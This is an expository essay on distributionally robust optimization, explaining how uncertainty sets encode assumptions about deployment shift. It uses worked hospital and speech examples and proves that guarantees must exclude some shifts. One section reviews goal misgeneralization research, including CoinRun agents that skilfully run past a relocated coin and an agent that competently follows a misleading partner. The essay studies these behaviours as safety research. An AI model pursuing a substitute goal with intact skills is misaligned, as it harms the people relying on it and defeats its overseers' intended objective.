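# Uncertainty sets as assumptions about deployment shift, and their limits for advanced AI

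## Worst-case training and goals that fail to carry over

Worst-case training fits a machine-learning model to perform tolerably even when conditions change after training. Engineers ordinarily fit a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it makes few mistakes on a large collection of examples. Worst-case training instead considers a family of possible conditions and selects the model that does best under the least favourable of them. Researchers mostly call this method distributionally robust optimization, or DRO. It is older than modern machine learning. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how a newsvendor should order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

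The guarantees of worst-case training depend on which conditions its uncertainty set contains. Developers must choose that set before deployment, and their choice is an assumption about how deployment will differ from training. If the assumption is wrong, an image classifier misreads more images. A system that pursues goals can also keep its skills in new conditions but use them to pursue the wrong goal.

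### Ordinary training, worst-case training and the guarantee

A situation is an input together with its right answer, such as a photograph of a bird and the bird's name. The training distribution, P, gives the probability of each situation in training, and the deployment distribution, Q, gives its probability in use. The loss measures how badly a model does on one situation. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. L(θ, Q) is the average loss of the model θ under Q.

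Ordinary training minimizes L(θ, P) over θ. In practice, it minimizes the average loss over a finite sample from P, which is called empirical risk minimization. This is sensible if Q equals P. Any difference between them is a distribution shift, and under a shift a low L(θ, P) may be very weak evidence about L(θ, Q).

Worst-case training begins with a set of distributions, the uncertainty set U(P). Many papers, the survey by Kuhn and colleagues among them, write "ambiguity set" for the same thing. The problem is then to

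minimize over θ the quantity max { L(θ, Q) : Q in U(P) }.

For each model, the inner step finds the distribution in the set on which that model does worst. The outer step finds the model whose worst result is least bad. (Strictly, the maximum should be a supremum, since the set may not contain a worst distribution.) Most sets in use today are neighbourhoods of P, and the families differ in how they measure closeness to P. A neighbourhood's radius determines how far from P it extends. At radius zero it contains only P, and the problem becomes ordinary training.

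The method's guarantee takes one line to prove:

if Q is in U(P), then L(θ, Q) ≤ max { L(θ, Q′) : Q′ in U(P) }, because no member of a collection exceeds its maximum.

The inequality holds for every model, regardless of how it was trained. Worst-case training selects the model with the smallest right-hand side. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) make this point in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, where they state the bound for all distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution. If Q lies outside U(P), the inequality does not bound the loss on Q, which may be small by luck or as large as the loss function permits.

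Even for shifts inside the uncertainty set, worst-case training guarantees only an upper limit on the expected loss. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their method may not beat ordinary training on shifts milder than the worst one. They also leave open how best to measure distance between distributions and what radius to use, though they offer two rules of thumb.

### Two models and one ceiling

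In an invented example, a company trains a speech recognizer on recordings from two groups of speakers, with 95% from group 1 and 5% from group 2. The company has two candidate models. Model A errs on 2% of group 1's recordings and 60% of group 2's. Model B errs on 6% and 10%, respectively.

On the training distribution, model A makes errors on 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9% of recordings and model B on 6.2%, so ordinary training selects model A.

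Now suppose the company expects more speakers from group 2 and defines the uncertainty set as every mixture in which their share is at most 20%. Both models do worse on group 2 than on group 1, so the worst mixture for both is the one with a 20% share from group 2. On that mixture, model A gets 13.6% of recordings wrong and model B gets 6.8% wrong, so worst-case training picks model B.

| Share of group 2 | Errors of model A | Errors of model B |
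|---|---|---|
| 5% (training) | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| 7.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 31.0% | 8.0% |

The two models tie where 2 + 58s = 6 + 4s, with s the share of group 2, which gives s = 4/54, or about 7.4%. With a ceiling of 7% on that share the company ships model A, and with a ceiling of 8% it ships model B, so whoever sets the ceiling effectively picks the model. If no shift happens, model B errs on 6.2% of recordings, compared with 4.9% for model A. If group 2 grows to half of all speakers, model B errs on 8%, above the 6.8% that the guarantee appeared to set as a maximum. If some recordings come from a third group that was absent from training, the error rate could be anything.

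Besides capping group 2's share, the set in the example changes the weight of whole groups together, and the result depends on that. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied sets that let the weight of each example change separately, as long as the distribution stays within a limited distance of P. They proved that when the loss counts errors, worst-case error over such a set ranks models in the same order as average training error, provided the worst-case error is below 100%. In the example, raising group 2's share from 5% to 20% multiplies its weight by four. If the same fourfold limit applies to each recording instead, the worst distribution puts as much weight as it can on the recordings a model gets wrong, from either group. Model A's worst-case error is then 4 × 4.9% = 19.6% and model B's is 4 × 6.2% = 24.8%,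 so the company would choose model A again.

The reversal in the invented numbers also appears in real data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, with waterbirds mostly on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images had a waterbird on land, so a network that learns to read the background will do well on average and badly on those birds. With a strong penalty on large parameters, ordinary training reached 95.7% accuracy on average and 21.3% on the worst group in the test images, while worst-case training over groups reached 96.6% and 84.6%. On a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognize hair colour and blond men were rare, worst-case training raised accuracy on the worst group from 37.8% to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy by about two points. Sagawa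 and colleagues' uncertainty set includes every mixture of the groups, with no limit on any group's share, so its worst case is the worst group alone. In the speech example, that would mean comparing 60% with 10%.

Their experiments also show that training can fall short of the guarantee. The inequality concerns the true average loss on a distribution, but training uses only a sample. Without the strong penalty, the networks fitted practically every training image, including those from rare groups, so the worst-case objective had almost nothing left to improve. On the face images, both methods then scored 41.1% on the worst test group. Choosing a good uncertainty set helped only when the penalty or early stopping kept the networks from memorizing their examples.

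A more recent paper, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), compares methods on census records in which a rare group makes up about 1% of individuals. Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 0.08, and standard worst-case training also did very badly. The paper's own method, which builds its uncertainty set from groups, reached 0.61. The margin deserves some caution because the paper was promoting that method, but the ordering is what one would expect from the result of Hu and colleagues.

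### The moved coin

In all these cases, failure means more mistakes of a familiar sort. In reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, the agent's goal can also fail to carry over to new situations. The standard illustration comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they have not met before. The agent's character starts at the left end of a level and a single coin lies at the right end, with obstacles between them that kill the character if it hits them. The coin is the only source of reward.

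Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with a coin at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach it reliably. At test time, the researchers put the coin in a random accessible place instead. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but generally went past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had required the same behaviour in every training level, and the agents' behaviour outside the training distribution was consistent with "go right".

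Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish the goal "go right" from the near-equivalent "go to the end wall" by making the wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which an agent reached the wall, it went through. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent collected nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it mostly ran into coins by accident on its way right.

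Accidents of this kind make raw scores misleading. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. According to the paper, the difference plausibly reflects only skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Still, the coin may have some influence on the agents' behaviour, since those that Langosco and colleagues trained missed it somewhat less often than a policy that ignored coins would have.

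The reward in these experiments was correct throughout, which distinguishes this case from a badly written objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction. It uses "goal misspecification" for cases where developers or users give a system an imperfect stand-in for what they want, and "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training, with the moved coin as the example.

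### Failure of capability and failure of goal

An agent that froze in front of the moved coin, or walked into the first obstacle, would also have scored badly, but that would have been a capability failure, in which skills do not carry over to the new situation. In goal misgeneralization, the skills carry over but serve a goal other than the intended one. *2-D Robustness*, a short note that Vladimir Mikulik published in 2019, therefore proposed treating robustness as two quantities, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended objective. More robust capabilities are not always better, because if a system has acquired the wrong objective, its overseers may prefer that it become confused in a new situation.

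Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, and in training a partner bot often showed it the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the helpful bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points, even though its input included its past rewards. It scored far below the 0 or 1 that standing still or moving at random would usually have earned. The more competent an agent is at pursuing the wrong goal, the more harm it can do.

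Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. One is that the agent is optimizing some reward, with the path's probability averaged over many possible rewards. The other is that the agent follows a fixed rule that maps observations to moves. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the true reward is low and, on average, the goal-directed explanation makes the paths more probable. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's former location and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after leaving its memorized route. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

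Shah and colleagues define the failure without reference to rewards, and add the condition that the model must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would make it perform the task well. Its behaviour must still fit some other goal. An agent that can pick up coins only at the end of a level therefore does not count.

In the discussion under Mikulik's note, one commenter argued that people distinguish incompetence from bad intent all the time, and that an experimenter can often do so too, with a little extra training or a different prompt. The commenter acknowledged that incompetent behaviour can always be described as the competent pursuit of some odd goal, since one can work backwards from any behaviour to a reward that it would maximize, but thought that rejecting the distinction on these grounds went too far. The commenter's argument seems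 sufficient for CoinRun, where the agent visibly clears the obstacles on its way past the coin. The diagnosis will be harder in systems with a wider range of behaviour.

Newer evidence suggests that goals of this sort have some regularity. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some on one kind of object and some on two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, nearly all with combinations of colour and shape it had not seen in training. A single score per object, fitted to part of an agent's choices, predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs, though nothing in training had rewarded such consistency. Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second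 goal lacked. The result may not transfer from toy mazes to large systems, but it counts against the hope that agents in unfamiliar situations will just behave erratically.

A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows how training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the intended goal and a substitute have exactly the same best policies in every training condition, but in some condition outside training, every policy that is best for the substitute does very badly by the intended goal. An agent that competently pursues the substitute everywhere is then also optimal for the intended goal throughout training. A training process that requires only capable agents with optimal behaviour may therefore return this agent, which fails in the outside condition. The lemma establishes that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

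In CoinRun, the collection is every level with the coin at the right-hand end. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right can both collect the coin in all of these levels. They therefore reach the same loss on every mixture of the levels, and training on the worst mixture can't separate them. Only a set that includes levels with the coin elsewhere can do that. A person who knows the game can name the missing levels, and adding even a few of them to training helps a good deal. For a far more capable system, whose possible substitute goals nobody has listed, it is unclear which uncertainty set would prevent it from learning the wrong goal, or whether its developers could train on that set.

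## What each kind of uncertainty set assumes

To judge whether any uncertainty set could include the levels where the coin is elsewhere, we need to know what commonly used sets include. Developers build all of them from the same few choices.

### The choices behind a set

Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, write most of these sets in one form:

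U = { Q : Δ(Q, P_ref) ≤ r }.

P_ref is the distribution at the centre of the set. It is usually the empirical distribution, which gives every training example equal weight. A developer can also move the centre, for instance by adding altered copies of the examples. Hanselle and colleagues put label smoothing in this category. Label smoothing replaces each certain answer with a slightly less certain one, which changes the centre without putting a set around it.

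Δ measures the distance between two distributions, and r is the radius. The choice of Δ also determines what stays fixed, because a change that is small under one measure may be infinitely large under another, and then no finite radius will include it. The last choice is the loss, which determines which distribution in the set is worst for a given model but does not affect which distributions belong to the set.

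The widest set contains every distribution over a list of possible situations. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the worst distribution in this set puts all its weight on the worst situation, so the developer discards all information about how often each situation occurs.

### One model, four changes

Suppose a hospital trains a model that takes a chest scan and the patient's age and returns a diagnosis. The right answer is the diagnosis that laboratory tests later confirm. A second hospital then installs the model. Four things might be different there (all the numbers are invented):

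- Older patients. People over 70 make up 20% of patients in training and 50% at the new hospital. For any given scan and age, the chance of each diagnosis is the same as before.
- A new scanner. The patients are alike, but the machine makes every image slightly brighter, so that no image exactly matches one the old machine could have produced.
- A different disease rate for the same scan. In both hospitals 5% of scans show a faint shadow. In training, 10% of the patients with such a scan had tuberculosis, and at the new hospital 30% do.
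- A new disease. At the new hospital, 1% of patients have an infection that nobody in the training data had.

### Reweighting the training situations

The most studied sets keep the training situations and change only their frequencies. Let p and q be the probabilities that P and Q give to a situation, so that q/p is the factor by which its frequency changes. An f-divergence ball is the set

{ Q : E_P[ f(q/p) ] ≤ ρ, with q = 0 wherever p = 0 },

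where E_P is the average under P and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f give different measures of distance. With f(t) = (t − 1)² it is the χ²-divergence, and with f(t) = t log t it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. A developer who uses such a ball assumes that everything the model will meet could have occurred in training, and that frequencies will change by a limited total amount, in any pattern whatever.

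When the share of older patients rises, each situation with a patient over 70 becomes 2.5 times as frequent, and every other situation falls to 0.625 of its former frequency. The χ²-divergence is 0.2 × 1.5² + 0.8 × 0.375² = 0.5625. When the disease rate changes, patients with a faint shadow and tuberculosis become three times as common, and those with a faint shadow and no tuberculosis fall to 0.78 of their former share. The divergence is only 0.022, because few patients have a faint shadow. A radius large enough to include the shift toward older patients therefore also allows much larger changes among these rare scans. Even if every patient with a faint shadow had tuberculosis, the divergence would be only 0.45.

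A simpler set caps the factor itself:

{ Q : q/p ≤ 1/α in every situation }.

Duchi and Namkoong show that these are exactly the subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the training population. A developer who uses this set assumes that the new hospital's patients could have been picked out from the old hospital's, as a group no smaller than α. The older population consists of all the training patients over 70 and a quarter of the rest, or 40% of the total, so it qualifies if α is 0.4 or less. The changed disease rate involves a factor of three, so it qualifies only if α is at most one third. With α = 0.4, the set includes the older patients and excludes the changed disease rate, although the χ²-divergence put the older patients about 25 times as far away. Which shift counts as larger depends on the measure the developer picked.

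Even among f-divergences, the same radius can allow different shifts. Duchi and Namkoong note that the faster f grows for large likelihood ratios, the smaller the ball of a given radius.

The set excludes the new scanner and the new disease at any radius, because in both cases Q gives probability to situations outside the support of P, the situations that had positive probability in training. Each situation includes the diagnosis, so if a certain kind of scan always came from a healthy patient in training, it comes from a healthy patient in every member of the set.

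Some choices of f rule out any Q that puts probability outside the support of P, while with others the developer has to impose this restriction. Kuhn and colleagues explain that for KL and χ², f(q/p) grows faster than q/p, so any probability outside the support makes the distance infinite. Total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, stays finite. If 1% of patients have the new disease and the rest are as before, the total variation distance is 0.01. In the same example, the KL divergence of Q from P is infinite, but that of P from Q is about 0.01. Most of the literature on total variation nevertheless requires Q to stay within the support.

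Dropping that requirement puts the new disease inside the set but does little for the patients who have it. If the loss counts errors, the worst distribution in a total variation ball of radius 0.01 moves 1% of the probability onto situations the model gets wrong. Every model gets some situations wrong, so each model's worst-case error is its training error plus one percentage point. The guarantee holds, but it gives the developer no reason to prefer a model that would cope better with the new disease.

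The choice of loss can undermine reweighting in general. As the previous section described, Hu and colleagues prove that an f-divergence ball ranks models as ordinary training does when the loss counts errors. In practice, developers train classifiers on a smooth substitute for the error count. Hu and colleagues also prove that, for two-way classification, any point where worst-case training on such a substitute settles is also one where ordinary training could settle with a steeper loss, which penalizes badly misclassified examples more heavily. The model becomes more sensitive to outliers, such as scans with a wrong diagnosis on file, and gains no general protection against changed frequencies. When the model predicts a number, such as the length of a hospital stay, and the developers care about the same squared error they train on, worst-case training can give the intended protection,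 although outliers remain a danger. Hu and colleagues attribute the problem in classification partly to the loss and partly to how freely the set allows examples to be reweighted, and they recommend assuming more structure in the shift.

### Named groups

The usual way to add structure is to name groups in the training data. With P_1, …, P_K as the distributions within the groups, the set is

{ λ_1 P_1 + … + λ_K P_K : the λ's are non-negative and add up to 1 }.

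A developer who uses a group-based set assumes that deployment will be some mixture of the groups named in advance, and that nothing will change within any group. With one group over 70 and one under, the set covers any share of older patients, provided that the over-70s at the new hospital resemble those at the old one. It leaves out the new disease, and it leaves out the new scanner unless that scanner was among the machines that produced the training data.

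Whether the uncertainty set allows the disease rate to change depends on how the developer defines the groups. Age groups exclude the change, since the chance of tuberculosis given the scan and the age stays fixed. Groups defined by diagnosis allow tuberculosis to become more common, provided that scans within each diagnosis look as before. Bayes' rule then implies that the odds of tuberculosis rise by the same factor for every scan. For the chance given a faint shadow to go from 10% to 30%, the odds must rise by a factor of about 3.9, for clear scans as well as faint shadows. The set therefore excludes a rise confined to faint shadows.

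Groups can also differ in difficulty. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, consider a group whose examples come from a deficient source, such as bad cameras. Every model does badly on that group, so worst-case training improves accuracy there slightly and reduces it greatly on all other groups. The reduction can be large even without a deficient source. In their example with a linear classifier, ordinary training classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while worst-case training classified 83% and 82% correctly.

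The remedy is to subtract a constant r_k from each group's loss before taking the maximum, so the developer minimizes max { L(θ, P_k) − r_k }. One natural choice for r_k is the lowest loss that any model of the same kind achieves on that group alone, which makes the objective a form of regret. Słowik and Bottou stress that someone has to set these constants, and that doing so amounts to specifying which combination of results is acceptable.

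Słowik and Bottou also prove that, for a finite set of distributions, any model that solves the worst-case problem, even locally, is a stationary point of the average loss on some fixed mixture of them, meaning that a small change in the parameters leaves that average unchanged to a first approximation. When the loss is convex in the parameters, this point is a minimum, so ordinary training on the right mixture would produce the same model. For neural networks the loss is not convex, and the point may even be a maximum. In the hospital example, if the loss is convex, training on the worst age group would be the same as ordinary training on one particular blend of ages, which the developer picks indirectly by choosing the groups and constants. They conclude that worst-case training moves the difficulty into specifying the problem. That seems right, though a developer may still find it easier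 to name the groups than to guess the blend.

### Changing the inputs and keeping the answers

Reweighting whole situations can change the right answers as well as the inputs. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, propose a set that allows only covariate shift. Writing P_X for the distribution of inputs and P(Y|X) for the chance of each answer given the input, the set is

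The uncertainty set { Q : P_X = α Q_X + (1 − α) Q′_X for some α ≥ α₀ and some Q′_X, with Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X) } assumes that deployment inputs come from a subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α₀ > 0 of the training distribution P. It also assumes that the distribution of labels given an input is the same in deployment as in training. The set therefore excludes any deployment distribution that gives positive probability to inputs with zero probability in training.

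A developer who uses this uncertainty set assumes that the new inputs could be any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α₀ of the old inputs, and that the distribution of answers for each input stays the same. The set includes the older patients if α₀ is at most 0.4, and excludes the changed disease rate.

One of their examples shows the difference. In 85% of the data points the input is positive and the outcome is noisy, and in the other 15% the input is negative and the outcome has no noise. The straight line through the origin that minimizes average absolute error is off by 1 on average in the minority and by about 0.8 in the majority. When the set can reweight inputs and outcomes together, the worst distribution consists largely of majority points where noise made the error large, and the resulting line still fits the minority badly. The worst distribution in the covariate-only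 set puts more weight on inputs with high average error, and the resulting line fits both groups. The two sets give the same worst case if each input has only one possible outcome, because then there is no noise to reweight.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how the labels are produced. Duchi and colleagues consider it appropriate when human annotators label the input by looking at it. It may be too optimistic when unmeasured factors influence the label, as in predicting whether offenders will reoffend without knowing their income or location. In the hospital, laboratory tests determine the label, so the rate of tuberculosis in the district can affect how likely a given scan is to be labelled positive. It could not if the label were simply an expert radiologist's reading of the scan. Duchi and colleagues also develop a looser version that allows unmeasured factors a limited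 influence.

The assumption also depends on the model's inputs. If developers leave out age, the arrival of older patients is no longer a pure covariate shift, because a faint shadow in an 80-year-old may indicate a different disease than the same shadow in a 30-year-old. An uncertainty set that was adequate for the model with age then excludes the change it was meant to include.

### Moving the inputs a little

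The Wasserstein ball { Q : W(Q, P) ≤ r } contains every distribution Q within distance r of P. The 1-Wasserstein distance W(Q, P) is the smallest average distance, measured by d(z, z′), that probability must move to turn P into Q. The ball includes distributions that put probability outside the support of P. In image classification, developers often let only the images change, by setting the distance between examples with different labels to infinity. They thereby assume that each new situation is an old one with a slightly altered image, and that the original label is still correct.

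This kind of set suits the new scanner. If the machine alters every scan by at most one unit of distance, a ball of radius 1 includes the shift. But the radius limits only the average movement, so the same ball also includes a distribution in which 95% of scans stay as they were and 5% move by 20 units, perhaps far enough to look like scans of different people. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, more often caps the movement of each input separately.

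Fixing the labels also means that every distribution in the ball has the same share of each diagnosis as the training data. Older patients usually have more disease, so no radius includes the shift toward them. Nor does any radius include the changed disease rate, which raises the share of tuberculosis by one percentage point. Even if young and old patients were equally ill, including the age shift would require a large radius. If a young patient's scan lies 20 units from an old patient's, moving 30% of the probability from young to old gives a distance of 0.3 × 20 = 6. A ball of radius 6 also includes a scanner that distorts every image six times as much as the real scanner does.

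The assumption about right answers can also fail inside the ball. Erasing a faint shadow may take less than one unit, in which case the set contains clear scans labeled as tuberculosis, though nobody could diagnose it from them. Conversely, a machine that shifts the picture a few pixels to the left may move it a long way in pixel distance, though a radiologist would hardly notice. Słowik and Bottou describe the same dilemma for adversarial examples, where a tight limit on pixel changes excludes alterations that people cannot see and a loose one allows alterations that people would find significant. Some scans of the new disease may also fall within the ball, but each is labeled with one of the old diagnoses.

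### Fixing a few averages

Moment sets are the oldest family, and the one that Scarf used for his newsvendor. They take a list of possible situations, Z, and restrict some averages:

{ Q on Z : E_Q[g] lies in F },

where g might be a patient's age and its square, and F the range of permitted values. A developer who uses such a set assumes that these averages will stay within the range, and nothing else.

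A set that fixes only the mean and standard deviation assumes little about the rest of the distribution. If the training patients have a mean age of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 years, the set contains a hospital in which an eighth of the patients are exactly 10 years old, three quarters exactly 50 and an eighth exactly 90. Kuhn and colleagues note that moment sets always include implausible distributions that ample data could rule out, and that this prompted researchers to build sets from distances between distributions. The set also excludes any hospital where the mean age is 60, even if the spread is the same. A version by Delage and Ye, which the survey also describes, lets the averages vary within limits. It includes the hospital with older patients if the developer allows the mean to move by half a standard deviation and the average squared distance from the old mean to grow by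 25%.

Restricting age doesn't restrict the scans or diagnoses, so the set includes the new scanner, the changed disease rate and, if the infection is on the list Z, the new disease. It also includes distributions in which the model gets every diagnosis wrong. The worst-case error is then 100% for every model, so the guarantee is true but useless. Moment sets work better when the uncertain quantity is one or two numbers, such as the demand for newspapers, and the loss varies smoothly with it.

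### What the families include

| Set | Older patients | New scanner | Different disease rate for the same scan | New disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² ball | From radius 0.56 | No | From radius 0.02 | No |
| Total variation ball, support free | From radius 0.3 | Only at radius 1, which includes everything | From radius 0.01 | From radius 0.01 |
| Subpopulations above share α | If α ≤ 0.4 | No | If α ≤ 1/3 | No |
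| Named age groups | At any share | No | No | No |
| Covariate-only, above share α₀ | If α₀ ≤ 0.4 and age is an input | No | No | No |
| Wasserstein ball, diagnoses fixed | No, if illness rises with age | From radius 1 | No | No |
| Limits on mean and spread of age | If the limits allow it | Yes | Yes | If on the list of situations |

The table treats each change separately, but a real move to another hospital would bring several at once. A shift with both older patients and a new scanner lies outside the χ² ball because of the scanner and outside the Wasserstein ball because of the patients. Training on each set in turn would not help, since neither contains the combination. The developer would need a set that allows both reweighting and movement. Hanselle and colleagues built a training procedure that can combine several such changes. In their experiments, well-chosen combinations often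 did better than the best single method, but the combination that worked varied with the task.

### Two readings of the radius

So far the radius has limited how much the new hospital may differ from the old one. Much of the literature instead uses the same formula to express doubt about P, since developers see only n examples from it. The ball is centered on the empirical distribution, and its radius is a confidence limit, like the margin of error in an opinion poll, that should shrink as examples accumulate. Kuhn and colleagues report that for one such family, the likelihood sets, the worst-case loss gives the tightest valid confidence bound in large samples when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

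The share of patients over 70 shows the difference. With 100 training patients, of whom 20 are over 70, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 12% to 28%. With 10,000 patients and the same proportion, it runs from 19.2% to 20.8%. The share at the new hospital is 50%, which lies outside both intervals, and the larger sample excludes it more firmly. With n training patients, the interval corresponds to a χ²-divergence radius of about 3.84/n, but a set needs a radius of 0.56 to include the new hospital's share. By that formula, the confidence set would include it only if the developers had trained on six patients or fewer.

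(Strictly, a KL or χ² ball around the empirical distribution may not contain P at all. It contains only reweightings of the n examples, and if scans vary continuously P gives each of those exact scans probability zero. The worst-case loss over the ball can still be a valid confidence bound on the average loss under P, which is all that this reading requires.)

A radius meant to limit future shift has no reason to shrink as the training data grow. Suppose two hospitals have identical patients and equipment, and so the same P. One sells its model to a children's clinic and the other to a nursing home. Any rule that computes a radius from the training data will, apart from chance, give both the same number, although their deployment distributions are very different. A rule that uses only samples of P cannot tell how far away Q is, however many samples there are. More data do make it easier to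 find the best model for a set that the developer has already fixed, but Duchi and Namkoong prove that this gets harder as the set grows. Halving the statistical error takes roughly four times as many examples for a χ² ball, and roughly eight times as many for a divergence whose f grows like t^1.5.

Some authors separate the two readings explicitly. Duchi and Namkoong write that the radius shrinks as ρ/n when the aim is low loss on P and stays fixed when the aim is robustness to shift. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, noting that papers with a formula much like theirs guard only against chance fluctuations in a finite sample.

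Other work confuses the two readings of an uncertainty set, as a correction for sampling error and as a set of possible deployment distributions, because the objective looks the same under both. Wasserstein balls appeal to people worried about shift because they include distributions with support beyond the training data. According to Duchi and Namkoong, however, most of the guarantees for these balls concern the loss on P, with a radius that shrinks to zero. A reader who combines those guarantees with the shift motivation would assume a guarantee about new hospitals that nobody has proved. A similar confusion can arise with named groups. Słowik and Bottou mention constants that shrink as a group's number of examples grows. These correct for small samples within a group, not for changes in the group by next year.

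Hanselle and colleagues list scarce data, unreliable labels and deployment shift as separate reasons for robust training. Their procedure then tunes the radius like any other setting, by its results on validation data, which developers hold back from training. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but the meaning of the chosen radius depends on where the validation data come from. If they come from P, tuning selects whatever radius best makes up for a limited sample, which may be close to zero when data are plentiful. The radius can reflect shift only if the validation data differ from P, and then it reflects the particular differences in those data.

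Duchi and Namkoong's two rules of thumb openly rely on such differences. One sorts the training examples by outcome into five equal groups, holds back a fifth of each, and chooses f and the radius by the loss on the worst group. The other tunes them on a small extra dataset from a subpopulation that is harder than average. Both use variation that developers can observe as a proxy for the shift that they can't. Duchi and Namkoong caution that the formal guarantee still covers only the resulting uncertainty set. At the training hospital, where the wards treat patients of different ages but all share a scanner, such a procedure might make a sensible allowance for age, but it would have no information about differences between scanners.

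## Why a guarantee must exclude some shifts

A developer who knows nothing about the next hospital's scanner might want a set so wide that no scanner could fall outside it. If the developer goes on widening the set to admit every change that could occur, the guarantee ends up with no content. The argument runs as follows:

1. The guarantee of worst-case training covers the members of the uncertainty set and no other distribution.
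2. If the set contains every distribution over inputs and labels, every deterministic classifier has a worst-case error of 100%.
3. A guarantee below 100% for such a classifier therefore requires a set that leaves some distributions out.
4. Enlarging a set never lowers a model's worst-case loss, and it usually costs some performance on the training distribution.

Premise 1 restates the inequality behind the guarantee. Premises 2 and 4 need proofs.

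### The set of all distributions

If the uncertainty set contains every distribution and there are at least two labels, any deterministic classifier h has a worst-case error rate of 100%. For any input x, there is a label y other than h(x), the label that h gives x. The set contains the distribution that puts all its probability on the pair (x, y), and h is always wrong under that distribution. For example, if the hospital's model reads a particular scan as tuberculosis, the set includes a hospital where every patient has exactly that scan and nobody has tuberculosis.

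The proof doesn't depend on how h was trained, so a carefully trained network and an untrained one have the same worst-case error. A classifier that picks each of K labels with probability 1/K does better, because it errs with probability 1 − 1/K on every pair, and so under every distribution. No classifier has a lower worst-case error, because on any input some label gets a probability of at most 1/K, and Q can put all its mass on that input and label. With two labels, the best classifier for the set of all distributions therefore ignores the scan and picks each label with probability 1/2.

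Requiring each input to keep its right label would rule out the absurd hospital in the proof. The set would then contain every distribution over inputs, with the labels fixed. A classifier that makes a single mistake anywhere would have a worst-case error of 100%, since Q can consist entirely of that mistake. The guarantee would therefore be informative only for a perfect classifier, whose worst-case error is 0%. Even this set excludes some shifts, namely all those that change the right answers.

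A gentler way to admit arbitrary change is to limit how much of it there can be. In Huber contamination, a model from robust statistics, a share 1 − ε of the probability follows a known distribution and the remaining share ε can follow any distribution at all. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, show that the worst-case loss over such a set is

(1 − ε) × (average loss under the known distribution) + ε × (largest loss in any situation).

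At ε = 1, this set contains all distributions. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a model with a 5% training error has a worst-case error of 5.95% at ε = 1%. For any ε below 1, ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by training error, as it did for the total variation ball.

Under Premise 3, an uncertainty set must exclude some shifts, and which ones depends on the model. Guaranteeing that model h errs at most 10% of the time amounts to assuming that deployment puts no more than 10% of its probability on situations h gets wrong. Checking this directly would require a list of h's mistakes, and therefore the right answers for situations that have not yet come up. Developers instead specify what the set excludes in terms they can state in advance, such as a distance, a cap on reweighting or a list of groups.

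Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the founding text of the theory, already treats the set as an input. It studies how to choose among actions when the distribution behind the data is unknown, and it assumes that this distribution belongs to a given class, which Wald calls "a datum of the decision problem". He adds that in most problems the class is a proper subset of all distributions. In his example of inspecting a batch of goods, the distributions in the class differ only in one unknown number, the share of defective units.

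### What a wider set costs

Suppose the uncertainty set V contains every distribution in the set U. For any model θ, the worst-case loss over V is at least as large as over U, because V includes the worst distribution in U. Now let θ* be the model with the lowest worst-case loss over V. Its worst-case loss over U is no larger, and the best model for U does at least as well as θ* on U. Widening the set therefore weakens the best guarantee a developer can get or leaves it unchanged.

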